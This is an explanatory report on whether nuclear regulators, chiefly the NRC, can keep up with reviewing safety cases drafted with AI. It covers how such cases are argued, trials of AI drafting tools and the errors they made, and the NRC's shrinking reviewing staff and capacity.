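# AI-Drafted Safety Cases and the Capacity of Regulators to Review Them

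## What is a safety case, and what does a regulator do with it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a facility is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that want to run nuclear reactors, large chemical works or offshore platforms write safety cases, and government regulators examine them when deciding whether the work may go ahead. The term is British. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors, and the main technical document in an application is the safety analysis report, which serves much the same purpose. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which authorizes its own facilities, calls its equivalent a documented safety analysis.

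Safety cases are long and slow to write. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and estimates that a large case takes several months to write. Developers have begun to draft parts of safety cases with AI, which in some trials took a day instead of weeks.

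### Claim, argument, evidence, assumption

The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to set out claims, arguments and evidence. In *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, a claim is an assertion that the company can show to be true with appropriate confidence. An argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence, and the evidence is the supporting facts, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The company should also state what the argument assumes. Big claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a full case branches like a tree.

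Take the claim that a reactor can get rid of its decay heat for 72 hours without electric power. Decay heat is what the radioactive material in the fuel goes on giving off after the chain reaction stops, and if nothing carries it away the fuel overheats and can melt. The figure of 72 hours is a common yardstick for "passive" designs, which rely on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, passive systems should work for that long without any action by operators or support from off the site. For an invented reactor with round numbers, the case might run like this:

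- Claim: after a total loss of power, the plant removes decay heat for 72 hours.
- Argument: hot water from the core circulates by itself through a heat exchanger that sits in a large tank. The tank boils, the steam condenses on the steel containment wall, and gutters carry the water back to the tank. The exchanger does its job as long as water covers it.
- Evidence: a calculation that decay heat turns 1,800 tonnes of water to steam in 72 hours, drawings that show 450 tonnes of water above the exchanger, and a laboratory test of condensation on a steel plate.
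- Assumption: 90 percent of the steam comes back as water.

The tank loses whatever does not return to it, so the loss over 72 hours is 1,800 × (1 − 0.90), or 180 tonnes. This is well below the reserve of 450 tonnes, so the claim holds. It would still hold if the return fell to 75 percent, where the loss would equal the reserve.

Now suppose that the laboratory plate was smooth, but the real wall has welds and brackets from which water drips to the floor, so only 60 percent returns. The tank loses 720 tonnes. At a steady rate of boiling, the exchanger would begin to uncover after 45 hours, and in practice sooner, since decay heat is greatest at the start. The sentence "Condensate return keeps the heat exchanger covered throughout the 72-hour period" is now false, but it reads as clearly and confidently as it did at 90 percent, and hardly any of the surrounding text has to change. Someone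 who checks the document for structure, tone and consistency will pass it. To find the error, a reviewer has to ask where the 90 percent came from and what sort of plate the laboratory used.

The example resembles a real reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, which cools its core after a loss of power in much the same way. In its design document, the exchanger's operation depends on the same assumption, that the steam condenses on the containment vessel and runs back through a gutter. The NRC had already certified the AP1000 as a standard design when Duke Energy sought licenses for two of them in Levy County, Florida. But Duke's application departed from that design, and the NRC recorded modifications to the condensate return among the changes.

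In March 2014 NRC reviewers sent Duke a question that put two statements from the design document side by side. The first was that the exchanger could remove decay heat "for an indefinite time", given the containment cooling system. The second was that the core cooling system could maintain safe shutdown for 72 hours. Each statement reads well alone, but they are different claims and need different evidence.

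### Who owns the argument

An American reviewer starts from federal regulations, which set out what a safety analysis report must contain, and the NRC's standard review plan, which tells staff what to check on each topic. The legal standard is broad, requiring "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, but reviewers mostly apply much narrower rules in their daily work. For example, one AP1000 applicant lowered the assumed power level in its analysis of a large pipe break from 3,468 to 3,434 megawatts of heat. Since the reactor's rated power is 3,400 megawatts, this reduced the allowance for measurement error from 2 percent to 1. The NRC's reviewers had a regulation that lets an applicant assume less than 102 percent of licensed power only if it demonstrates that the lower figure still accounts for the uncertainties.

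ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* explains that most license conditions in Britain set goals and leave the specifics to the licensee. The licensee must show that it has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable", but it can largely choose how to build the argument. ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation or layout. As the owner of the case, the licensee must understand its assumptions and limits, have the technical ability to act on work that contractors did for it, and disclose where it used AI. ONR's inspectors then assess samples of the case, chosen with the hazard in mind, rather than trying to verify every page.

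When ONR assessed the AP1000, its inspectors raised the same concern as the Americans. ONR made validation of the tank's cooling function one of 51 issues Westinghouse had to resolve before safety-related construction could begin at a British site.

The two systems therefore differ in emphasis. NRC staff do not recheck every calculation either, and they too ask open questions about what can go wrong and how likely it is. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) also describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the American rules. Still, the two systems are probably open to different failures. When the required contents and acceptance criteria are public and detailed, a fluent document can satisfy much of the review by matching them. Inspectors who sample may miss a flawed page because it is outside their sample.

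Other hazardous industries use similar documents. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases. Regulations made in 1992 require this in Britain, and an operator may not run an offshore installation until the regulator has accepted its case. The most hazardous British chemical sites write a comparable safety report under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, and ONR lets nuclear operators reuse material from these reports in their safety cases. ONR's guide quotes Cullen's remark, from a later inquiry into a rail crash, that such regimes should get people thinking "as actively as they can" about how to reduce risk.

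### An NRC review from start to finish

The process starts with voluntary pre-application talks, in which the developer describes its design to NRC staff, often sends in early reports on the hardest topics, and learns what the staff will want to see. To apply for a construction permit, the developer then submits environmental and financial information and a preliminary safety analysis report, which covers the preliminary design and its safety features. An operating license comes later, unless the developer applies for a combined license that covers both construction and operation.

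Next comes the acceptance review, the regulator's first check that an application is complete enough for detailed review. The staff check that the necessary material is included and assess whether it is correct later. If the application passes, the NRC dockets it and the schedule starts. When the NRC accepted Duke's application for an early site permit at Belews Creek, North Carolina, in February 2026, its acceptance letter set a date of May 2027 for the final safety evaluation, 15 months later. For certain combined licenses, Congress set the schedule in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. As the NRC (2026) summarizes the Act, the staff must issue the safety evaluation within 18 months of docketing, and the final decision is due within 25 months.

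Most of the labor goes into the technical review. Specialists compare the parts of the report in their fields with the regulations and the review plan. In an audit, they look at calculations and records that the applicant keeps in its own files. When they need an answer on the official record, they send a request for additional information, a formal question that the applicant must answer. The March 2014 question about the heat exchanger was one of these requests. They can also run a confirmatory calculation, which is their own analysis to check the applicant's result.

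The staff then record their findings and reasons in a safety evaluation. The NRC published its *Final Safety Evaluation Report for Combined Licenses for Levy Nuclear Plant* in May 2016, for an application dated July 2008. NRC staff now begin drafting evaluations early in the review, and the agency has cut its estimates of review time and resources by at least 15 percent.

A second group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the application. Congress created it to advise the Commission, the five-member body that heads the NRC, on reactor hazards independently of the staff. According to NRC records, the committee generally recommended approval of the Levy application in December 2011 and wrote again in April 2016 about exemptions from the certified design. Condensate return was on the agenda of its April 2016 meeting.

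A rule that the NRC published on November 17, 2026 will limit the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including those that involve "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments first. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the agency says the change puts the committee's expertise where it matters most. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors, says the committee had been rechecking work that the NRC's full-time staff had already finished. Gayed reports that 85 coming license renewals will no longer go to the committee automatically, saving an estimated 87.5 review hours each.

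The hearing has changed more. Since 1957, the law has required one on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects. In practice, the NRC long used it to check, at the end of the review, that the staff had done an adequate job. For the Levy application, the agency's senior staff official submitted the finished review to the commissioners in June (McCree, 2016, *Staff Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*). They held the hearing in July and found the staff's review adequate in October (NRC, 2016).

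The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) ended that practice in June. Staff now hold the hearing about 30 days after docketing, as a public meeting where local people can offer information early in the review. Anyone who wants to contest a specific safety issue can still request a separate hearing. The Commission argues that another formal check is "simply unnecessary" because its staff have the prime responsibility for technical fact-finding and already consult the commissioners and the advisory committee on significant new designs.

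That argument is reasonable for a novel reactor, which the committee will still review. It is weaker for a license renewal or for matters outside the committee's new scope, where the staff's technical review will in effect be the only independent one unless somebody contests the application.

The regulator decides last and may attach conditions to a license. One condition of the Levy license, issued after eight years of document review, was that Duke perform a heat-up test of the AP1000's cooling tank before operating the plant.

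### What review adds

The most obvious use of review is to find errors, but reviewers know far less about the plant than its designers do. Yu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, describe reviewers who must find the argument in hundreds of pages before they can judge it, and who may fall back on superficial rounds of review that deal mainly with presentation. Such reviews can miss errors in the argument itself.

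Review also gives applicants a reason to check their work before they submit it. An engineer who expects a specialist to ask about the steel plate, for example, may inspect it first. Nobody records the errors that applicants correct this way, so the benefit is hard to measure and easy to overlook when counting the review hours saved.

Reviewers' questions also test whether the applicant understands its own plant. The safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf consider this understanding central to licensing. They argue that the paperwork is a means to a more basic end, "that those responsible for the risks should understand and control them." The original document can't test this as questions do, because in answering them the applicant has to explain its reasoning to someone who can ask again. In the Levy record, when the NRC asked Duke about the heat exchanger, Grumbir and Kitchen, writing for APOG,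 a company that represented AP1000 owners, passed the question on in a form of their own, presumably because the designer knew the answer and the utility did not. This was not improper, but a regulator learns something about a future operator from how many parties a question has to pass through before it is answered.

All of this takes time from experts at both the applicant and the regulator. AI drafting lets applicants produce more text, sooner, while the number of qualified reviewers stays limited and, in the United States, the deadlines stay fixed. It also lets a company produce safety arguments that none of its engineers has worked through. The questions for safety assurance are whether reviewers can still find the wrong input, whether applicants will still inspect the steel plate before they file, and what regulators can do if the answer to either is no.

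## How do applicants draft licensing documents with AI, and how good are the drafts?

AI drafting tools for licensing work mostly assemble the chapters a regulator expects from calculations, design descriptions and older safety documents that engineers have already written. When Idaho National Laboratory (2025), a DOE research site, announced a trial of Microsoft's drafting tool, it said that the tool performs no analyses and only constructs documents for people to verify. For the cooling tank in the earlier example, such a tool would probably find the 90 percent in the laboratory report, copy it into the chapter and cite the report correctly, but nothing in that task would prompt it to check the steel plate.

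Even assembling licensing documents was hard to automate for a long time. In Microsoft's *Generative AI for Permitting*, Conor Kelly, who worked on the tool, recalls that the team first tried ordinary software and found the problem "intractable" because the source material was too varied and each document needed its own format.

### From template to draft

The fullest public account of the process comes from Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a case study that the Idaho laboratory issued in February 2026. They used a pre-release version of Microsoft's tool, which works roughly like this:

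1. The team enters an outline of the document. Idaho's came from NEI 21-07, a guide to the contents of a safety analysis report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Under each heading, someone writes a prompt that sets out the content, the level of detail and the sources to use.
2. The team uploads the source documents, and the software splits them into chunks. Idaho's standard chunk was 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), or about two pages.
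3. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. These lists serve as the index.
4. For each section, the software finds the chunks that best match the request and passes them to a language model with the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still draw on its training, but it also has the plant's own documents to work from.
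5. Several "agents", which are copies of the model with different instructions, divide up the work. One coordinates, one does research, one writes the section in several passes, and one reviews it.
6. An expert corrects the draft.

Most of the human effort before the last step goes into the setup. After that, the team can regenerate the document repeatedly with little extra work. Sinha Roy and colleagues also connected the tool to a database of the laboratory's design records, so that the research agent could look up current requirements as well as uploaded files. If this works reliably, a design change could appear in the next draft without anyone having to remember to add it.

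The indexing step had a serious weakness in this trial. Its embedding model dated from 2022 and could process only text, but many of the source documents gave parameters in tables or used diagrams to show how systems connect. The tool could therefore fail to retrieve a number that was in the library.

### What the retrieval settings change

Sinha Roy and colleagues tested five retrieval settings on one section of the chapter, about the plant's major structures. The most revealing was minimum relevance, the score a chunk must reach before the software will use it. When they lowered it from their usual 80 percent to 20 percent, the section gained decontamination facilities, secondary control centers and spare equipment. Many nuclear facilities have these, but the researchers could not clearly tie them to the documents for this one. They call the result "generic-but-plausible" and associate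 low thresholds with a higher risk of hallucination, content that an AI model presents as fact without support in its sources.

The library may have contributed, because it held industry guidelines and Idaho's standardized safety analysis report alongside the plant's own documents, and a loose threshold lets in more of that general material. At a threshold of 100 percent, the text stayed close to its sources but lost specific details, such as the wind and snow loads on the buildings.

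The other settings involved similar compromises. With chunks of 300 tokens, the draft covered the reactor building in depth but neglected the other structures. Chunks of 600 tokens produced the densest technical text, while at 2,400 the draft repeated the section on the reactor building almost word for word. Neighboring chunks can overlap so that a definition near a boundary is not lost. With no overlap, the draft tended to end before it reached the cooling systems, and with too much, it repeated itself.

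The team also varied how much surrounding text the tool retrieved. When the tool retrieved only the matching chunks, the language became generic. When it also retrieved the two chunks on either side of each match, the text flowed better but included a placeholder for dimensions "to be confirmed from ECAR-7264", one of the engineering reports. When the team allowed six chunks from each document, the model added a comment on its own work that began "I recommend focusing first on the reactor building".

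This is fairly weak evidence about the best settings. The paper's evaluation relied on reading the outputs, and it mentions repeat runs for only one of the five settings. The same prompt produces different text each time, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance. The result for low relevance is easier to believe than the rest because it follows from how retrieval works. It also matters more to a regulator, who receives the finished chapter and cannot tell from it where the applicant set the threshold.

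### One chapter for a hypothetical reactor

The Idaho case study covered one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis, the one that describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case. The plant was a hypothetical reactor, a generic high-temperature gas-cooled design, in a real test facility called DOME. DOME is inside the containment of an old experimental reactor and can host reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat.

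Nuclear safety analysts read the chapter and found a usable first draft with many faults. It described emergency core cooling systems and chemical shim, which belong to other kinds of reactor and which the generic gas reactor does not rely on. In chemical shim, operators of a water-cooled reactor adjust the chain reaction by changing the amount of boric acid in the water. One analyst objected to the draft's power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what DOME can host, and suspected that the model had generalized from larger gas reactors. An analyst also thought a passage on hydrogen production was unnecessary.

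The chapter also lacked values for the shutdown margin, which measures how firmly the control system can hold the reactor shut down, and the effective delayed neutron fraction, which affects how quickly the reactor's power can change. According to Sinha Roy and colleagues, the engineers had not finalized these values, so the tool could not have found them. But the analysts also complained that the chapter did not clearly mark system boundaries or give each system's importance to safety, and some of these problems probably arose because the tool could not read tables.

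Other faults were more obvious. The draft contained instructions from the prompts, first-person statements and fragments of conversation between the agents. The software limited how many turns the agents could take, and sometimes cut them off mid-discussion and put the discussion in the document. Some sections summarized what they should contain instead of providing it. The function for checking the whole document's consistency did not work.

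### Three tools compared

For the section on major structures, the Idaho team gave the same prompt to Microsoft's tool and two general chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The team scored each response from 1 (poor) to 5 (fully meets expectations).

| | Microsoft's tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
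| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The worst error the team reports is a wrong leak limit for the containment, the shell meant to keep radioactive material inside the building. Engineers test the containment by raising the pressure inside to 10 pounds per square inch above normal and measuring how fast gas escapes. The design document sets a limit of 5,500 cubic centimeters per second, which ChatGPT and Claude gave correctly. Microsoft's tool gave 10,500, nearly double, and the team found no source for that figure.

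This error makes the draft's requirement less safe, because a building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimeters per second would pass it despite failing the design requirement.

ChatGPT's section scored 5 for factual correctness, but it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically when something goes wrong. Someone who checked each statement against its source could have approved the section without noticing the omission.

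Claude's section did best on traceability, the ability to follow a statement back to the calculation or record behind it. It cited a document and section number for each piece of technical information. But the passage that Sinha Roy and colleagues quote to show the section's technical quality, which scored 5 out of 5, seems inconsistent about the number of channels in the protection system. It describes "2-out-of-4" voting, which normally means that any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown, and then refers to "Three independent and isolated channels (A, B, and C)". The voting figure is in curly brackets, which might mark a provisional value, and the mismatch may come from the design documents. A reviewer would still want to know how many channels the reactor has.

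The weakest result, 2.5, came from Microsoft's tool running GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The laboratory chose GPT-4o because it could use nothing newer than the GPT-4 series in its secure government cloud. The cloud provider planned to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 at the end of March 2026. By late 2026 all three models in the comparison had successors, so the 2.5 is a poor guide to what an applicant could produce now. The score also doesn't measure GPT-4o alone, because Microsoft's tool differed from the chatbots in its software and in how it found its sources.

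The perfect score needs just as much caution, because it covers one section, the scoring was qualitative, and the paper acknowledges that no objective standard exists for judging AI-written nuclear documents.

### Where the 50 percent comes from

The analysts estimated that starting from the AI draft would save about 50 percent of the time needed to write the safety analysis by hand. This expert judgment deserves some weight, especially since the people who operated the tool were not nuclear safety specialists. But nobody timed any team doing the work, and the analysts had seen only an introductory chapter, which is largely descriptive. A chapter on accident analysis depends much more on calculations, which the tool does not perform.

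It is also unclear how much checking the estimate includes. An editor can remove stray prompts quickly, but finding the wrong leak rate requires opening the design document. Any other figure could also be wrong, so the editor has to check them all. Engineers who write a chapter by hand look up the figures as they go and learn about the plant by doing so.

Idaho had planned a stricter test. In a methods paper with the same main title, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) proposed that independent experts compare the AI draft with the safety analysis DOE had already approved for DOME. DOE staff would then conduct a mock review, and the project would count as a success if the draft met DOE's acceptance criteria. The case study used a newer template, which ruled out a direct comparison with the approved analysis, and it reports no mock review.

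The planning paper also makes the bolder claim that the approach could cut both writing time and "regulatory review cycles" by as much as 50 percent. In March, the Department of Energy (2026) repeated this as something that a recent study had "highlighted". The paper describes a method and gives no results. A small trial and some expert opinion support the 50 percent figure for writing, but the figure for review is speculative because the case study did not measure regulatory review.

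Despite these gaps, Sinha Roy and colleagues say LOTUS, another Idaho test facility, will be the first project to use the tool for its safety documents. They want the tool used "to the maximum extent practicable".

### The 208-page day

A month after the Idaho report, the Department of Energy announced a faster demonstration, in which the startup Everstar used its tool Gordian to produce a 208-page document in one day. According to the department, a team of people typically needs four to six weeks for the same task.

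Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis, written in the format DOE uses for its own facilities, into part of an NRC license application. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identifies that part as chapter 5 and lists the inputs as three sets of safety documents by human experts, all for the Idaho site, its DOME facility or the same generic gas reactor. The tool could also consult the NRC's public document library and federal regulations. The day of drafting therefore followed a great deal of expert work, and most of the engineering judgment in the 208 pages already existed before Gordian started.

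Everstar's approach constrains the model more than the Idaho setup did. Experts wrote "skill modules", structured instructions for each step. These tell the model to state only what it can cite. They also show which DOE material answers which NRC requirement and include routines for checking the output. The department says the tool produced a thorough list of missing and incomplete information. That could be very useful, because applicants could fill the gaps before filing instead of waiting for the NRC to ask.

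One expert evaluated the document. In its announcement, the department praised the document's "quality, rigor, and depth" and promised that Gordian's output is "computed and verified, not inferred". A department spokesperson was more measured with Nuclear News, quoting the expert's view that the document was "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. The spokesperson also said the tool needed refinement in distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges, a fault the announcement omits.

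The difference between an operating range and a safety limit is basic to reactor safety. Suppose that a reactor normally runs with its coolant between 700 and 750°C, and that the fuel is safe up to 850°C. The crew keeps the plant within the operating range, and the 100-degree gap gives them time to react if something goes wrong. A document that gives 850°C as the top of the operating range removes that gap, even though every number in it appears in the source. The spokesperson did not give an example, so it is unclear whether Gordian's mistakes reduced the safety margin in this way.

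The comparison of one day with four to six weeks also omits some human work, because the department does not give the hours that experts spent writing the skill modules or evaluating the result. If each of the 208 pages contained five statements worth checking, and an engineer needed five minutes to trace each one, the work would take about 87 hours, or 11 working days for one person. That would still be less than six weeks of a team's time, but checking would account for most of the time spent on the document.

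### Who is using these tools on real applications?

American nuclear plants now commonly use AI, but mostly for work other than drafting licensing documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year and that most had taken it. One such product is NIVA, an assistant that the California company Atomic Canyon launched in August after collaborating with several industry bodies (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025) reports hundreds of uses across all plant departments, many for finding information. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes tools that Southern Nuclear employees have built for maintenance, operations and safety.

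There is much less evidence about license applications. In *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025), Guerra and Khlaaf wrote that AI labs, nuclear suppliers and license holders had proposed language models for licensing documents and in some cases deployed them. Duke Energy gave a talk on AI in plant license renewal in March 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Lacich's *AI For Permitting*, which Microsoft and Idaho presented to the NRC that September, lists two pilot projects on NRC applications: the license renewal of a small reactor at Idaho State University, and a manufacturing license or design certification for the startup Radiant. These sources don't establish that any application filed with the NRC contained AI-written text.

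The best-known claim is a 92 percent cut in permitting time at Aalo Atomics, a startup that wants to mass-produce small reactors for data centers. Guidroz (2025), in *Aalo Atomics Collaborates With Microsoft to Advance AI-driven Solutions in Nuclear*, called the companies' work on permitting a success. Microsoft's *Aalo Atomics sees 92% cut in permit time with Azure* (2026) says that Aalo "anticipates" a cut from four years to four months. The article's figure of $80 million in yearly savings is also a forecast, for a time when Aalo builds hundreds of reactors a year. But in a blog post on its partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft wrote that Aalo "has reduced" the process by 92 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and Nvidia launch AI partnership* reported this as a cut in workload that Aalo had already made.

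On April 30, 2026, DOE approved Aalo's documented safety analysis for a test reactor in Idaho. Arafat (2026), in *DOE-Idaho Approves Aalo's Documented Safety Analysis for the Aalo-X Critical Test Reactor*, attributes the approval to "many people doing difficult, detailed work over a long period" and does not mention AI. Aalo may have used AI anyway, but the approval would have been the obvious occasion to advertise a tool that had done much of the drafting. The only result that Microsoft's account of licensing work at Aalo gives in the present tense is that Aalo now creates environmental reports in hours instead of weeks. Those reports are a separate part of an application from the safety analysis.

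Christine Riegler, Aalo's head of project development, also says of the tool in Microsoft's account, "If it doesn't have the answer, it doesn't make something up." Idaho's trial of a pre-release version contradicts this, since the tool made up the leak rate. The version at Aalo may be better, but neither company has published a test.

Bradley Fox, the head of Nuclearn, which supplies AI to more than 65 reactors, gave a more useful vendor account in the presentation *Automating 50.59s with AI*. It covers the narrower task of deciding whether a plant may make a change without asking the NRC first. When Fox gave this task to Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, it produced four neat screening questions. According to Fox, the industry guidance has two, and the model had mixed up different stages of the process. Nuclearn's own system makes more than 80 calls to a language model just to complete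 the first stage, which people find easy. Fox sells that system, and so has a reason to show the simple approach failing. But Fox is also frank about the system's limits, and answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the finished report is rigorous enough.

As of late 2026, no applicant seems to have said publicly that AI drafted the safety analysis report in its NRC application, though some may have used AI without announcing it. The publicly documented cases are two government demonstrations on a hypothetical reactor, a few pilot projects and a planned use at LOTUS.

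### Which errors would a reader notice?

The table lists mistakes from these trials in order from easiest to hardest to find, except for the last row, which comes from the invented cooling tank example and is the hardest to find.

| Error | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover machine text | First-person comments, placeholders | Ordinary attention |
| Features of another reactor | Boric acid control in a gas-cooled design | Knowledge of the reactor type |
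| Omission | No reactor protection system | A list of what should be there |
| Plausible generic content | A secondary control center | The design documents for this plant |
| Wrong value | Leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500 | The source of that number |
| Right value, wrong role | A safety limit given as an operating range | The source, and an understanding of how engineers use the number |
| Faithful copy of a bad input | 90 percent condensate return | Knowledge of how someone obtained the number |

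An applicant's editors should catch nearly everything in the first two rows. Better models will also make fewer of these errors, but reviewers will then lose a useful warning. The analysts could tell from the stray prompts in the Idaho chapter that the text was unfinished, and a reader who has just seen boric acid in a gas reactor will check the next number more carefully. If a cleaner draft still contains a wrong leak rate, nothing in the surrounding paragraphs will make a reader suspect it.

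Reviewers need different methods to catch omissions and generic content. A checklist based on the template would expose an omission such as a missing protection system. Generic content is harder to catch because it can sound like a safety improvement. Few readers object to a secondary control center, for example, but it becomes a problem when another part of the safety case relies on it and nobody has built it.

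Good citations make a wrong value much easier to catch. If the draft gives the document and section, a reader can check the leak rate in a minute or two. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that "Even minute errors can compromise nuclear safety thresholds". Most small errors in a long document won't, but the leak rate was itself a safety threshold, and a difference of one or two digits nearly doubled it. A reader who doesn't understand the design can't tell beforehand which numbers matter this much.

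Citations help much less with the errors in the last two rows. Someone who checks the reference for a confused operating range will find the same number in the source and may well accept it. In the condensate return example, the safety case is wrong even though the citation is correct.

The frequency of each type of error is unknown. Idaho's part of the 2025 presentation to the NRC included a plan to "Quantify error rates", but the case study that followed gave examples and scores for a single section. Everstar's demonstration produced one expert's verdict, and DOE is still developing a rubric to grade the tool. An applicant who receives 208 pages from one of these tools therefore has no good way to estimate how many wrong numbers they contain or how long to keep looking for them.

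## How far can drafting outrun review?

The NRC's capacity to review applications depends on how many qualified people it has and how many hours a year each can spend on reviews. Both numbers fell in 2026, while developers were gaining tools that can draft a chapter in a day.

### Fewer reviewers, with fewer hours each

Between July 2024 and June 2026, the NRC lost about 500 more staff than it hired, mostly to voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. The NRC's budget for fiscal year 2026 covered 2,802 full-time positions, but by June the agency expected to use about 2,450 of them, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. From October 2025 to June 2026, 357 people left and 72 joined. Net losses slowed in the last three of those months, when 68 left and 55 joined.

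These totals include inspectors, lawyers and office staff, and the licensing offices seem to have lost less than the agency as a whole. The main reactor office and a new Office of Advanced Reactors together expected to use about 505 positions, compared with 522 budgeted for the main office alone. This comparison is rough because of a reorganization in June.

The agency's fees give a better idea of reviewing time. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so each year it estimates how many hours its staff can spend directly on licensing, inspection and similar work. The estimate in *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) is 1,481 hours per person, down from 1,507 the year before. The 2026 budget also has about 121 fewer people in such work, mainly because of resignations. That is a loss of some 179,000 hours a year, although an accounting change explains part of the drop. The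 hourly rate rose from $318 to $337, largely because the agency now spreads its overhead over fewer people. Developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154.

Replacing the lost staff has been slow. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC three new powers to hire, pay and reward people, and by July 2026 the agency had used one of them, awarding $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 staff. Officials told GAO they first needed a workforce inventory, but the agency has repeatedly delayed the planning tool for it. In an earlier report, GAO (2026) found that the NRC had implemented none of nine priority recommendations from 2025. FedScoop reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut another 196 full-time jobs. But Congress raised the agency's 2026 budget by $27.4 million, partly for advanced reactor licensing, so lack of money is only part of the problem.

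### What one application costs to review

The NRC tells each applicant how many hours of work it expects the review to take. It publishes these estimates in dollars, multiplying the hours by its full hourly rate, so dividing by that rate gives the hours. The ranges below use the 2025 and 2026 rates and cover both safety and environmental reviews.

| Application | NRC's estimate | Approximate hours |
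|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, Tennessee: construction permit, one reactor | $9.35 million | 28,000–29,000 |
| Long Mott, Texas: construction permit, four reactors | $10.4 million | 31,000–33,000 |
| Fermi America, Texas: combined license, four AP1000s | $21.0 million | 62,000–66,000 |

A new design can take much more. NuScale Power developed one of the first small modular reactors to seek American approval. Before applying, it had used 43,000 hours of NRC staff time, at a cost of more than $11 million, according to Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* puts the application at 12,000 pages. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* records its arrival in January 2017, and the staff approved the design in August 2020, more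 than three and a half years later.

In an Argonne National Laboratory presentation, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) gives much larger figures for NuScale, $500 million and seven years, and contrasts them with the year and a half that the government now allows. The comparison is misleading if readers take the $500 million to be the cost of NRC review. The NRC billed all its applicants and licensees a total of $417 million in service fees over fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so one design can hardly have cost $500 million in fees. Most of the money presumably went into NuScale's own design work, testing and analysis. The formal review also took only about half of the seven years.

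The review itself had problems that better drafting might not have fixed. In its lessons from the case, the NRC lists four main areas of difficulty, including design changes during licensing and how its own staff handled audits and requests for information.

### Eight applications or sixteen

Suppose that the NRC can spend 480,000 hours a year on reviewing new reactors and that each application needs 60,000 hours, close to the Fermi America estimate. At 1,481 hours per person, that is enough work for 324 reviewers, who can finish eight applications a year. If sixteen arrive each year, the queue grows by eight annually. After three years, 24 applications are waiting, and a company that files then will wait three years before its review starts. To avoid the queue with the same staff, the NRC would have to give each application half the hours.

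The example's supply of 480,000 hours a year is generous. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the NRC billed $9.3 million for work on permits and licenses for new reactors, which represents between 28,000 and 60,000 hours, depending on how much of it the agency charged at the reduced rate. To reach 480,000 hours a year, the NRC would have to hire many people or reassign staff who work on existing plants, which account for most of its reactor work.

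Demand is harder to estimate. At the end of June, the NRC had seven open licensing cases for new reactors. GAO says the agency expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, and Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) describes an "expected wave". Neither description gives planners a number for 2027 or 2028, and some companies that announce reactors never apply.

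Trouble starts well before applications exceed capacity. Applications arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a busy regulator builds up a queue even if it can keep up on average. For a single team that takes cases in order, with random arrivals and random review times, queueing theory gives a simple result:

Total time = service time ÷ (1 − utilization)

Service time is the length of a review once it starts, and utilization is the share of capacity in use. Including the wait, an application takes five service times at 80 percent utilization and twenty at 95 percent.

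A real regulator reviews several applications at once, which reduces the effect. The table shows results for the illustration under the single-team formula and its standard extension to several teams. In one column, the whole staff works on one application at a time and finishes each in a month and a half. In the other, eight teams work in parallel, and each takes a year per application.

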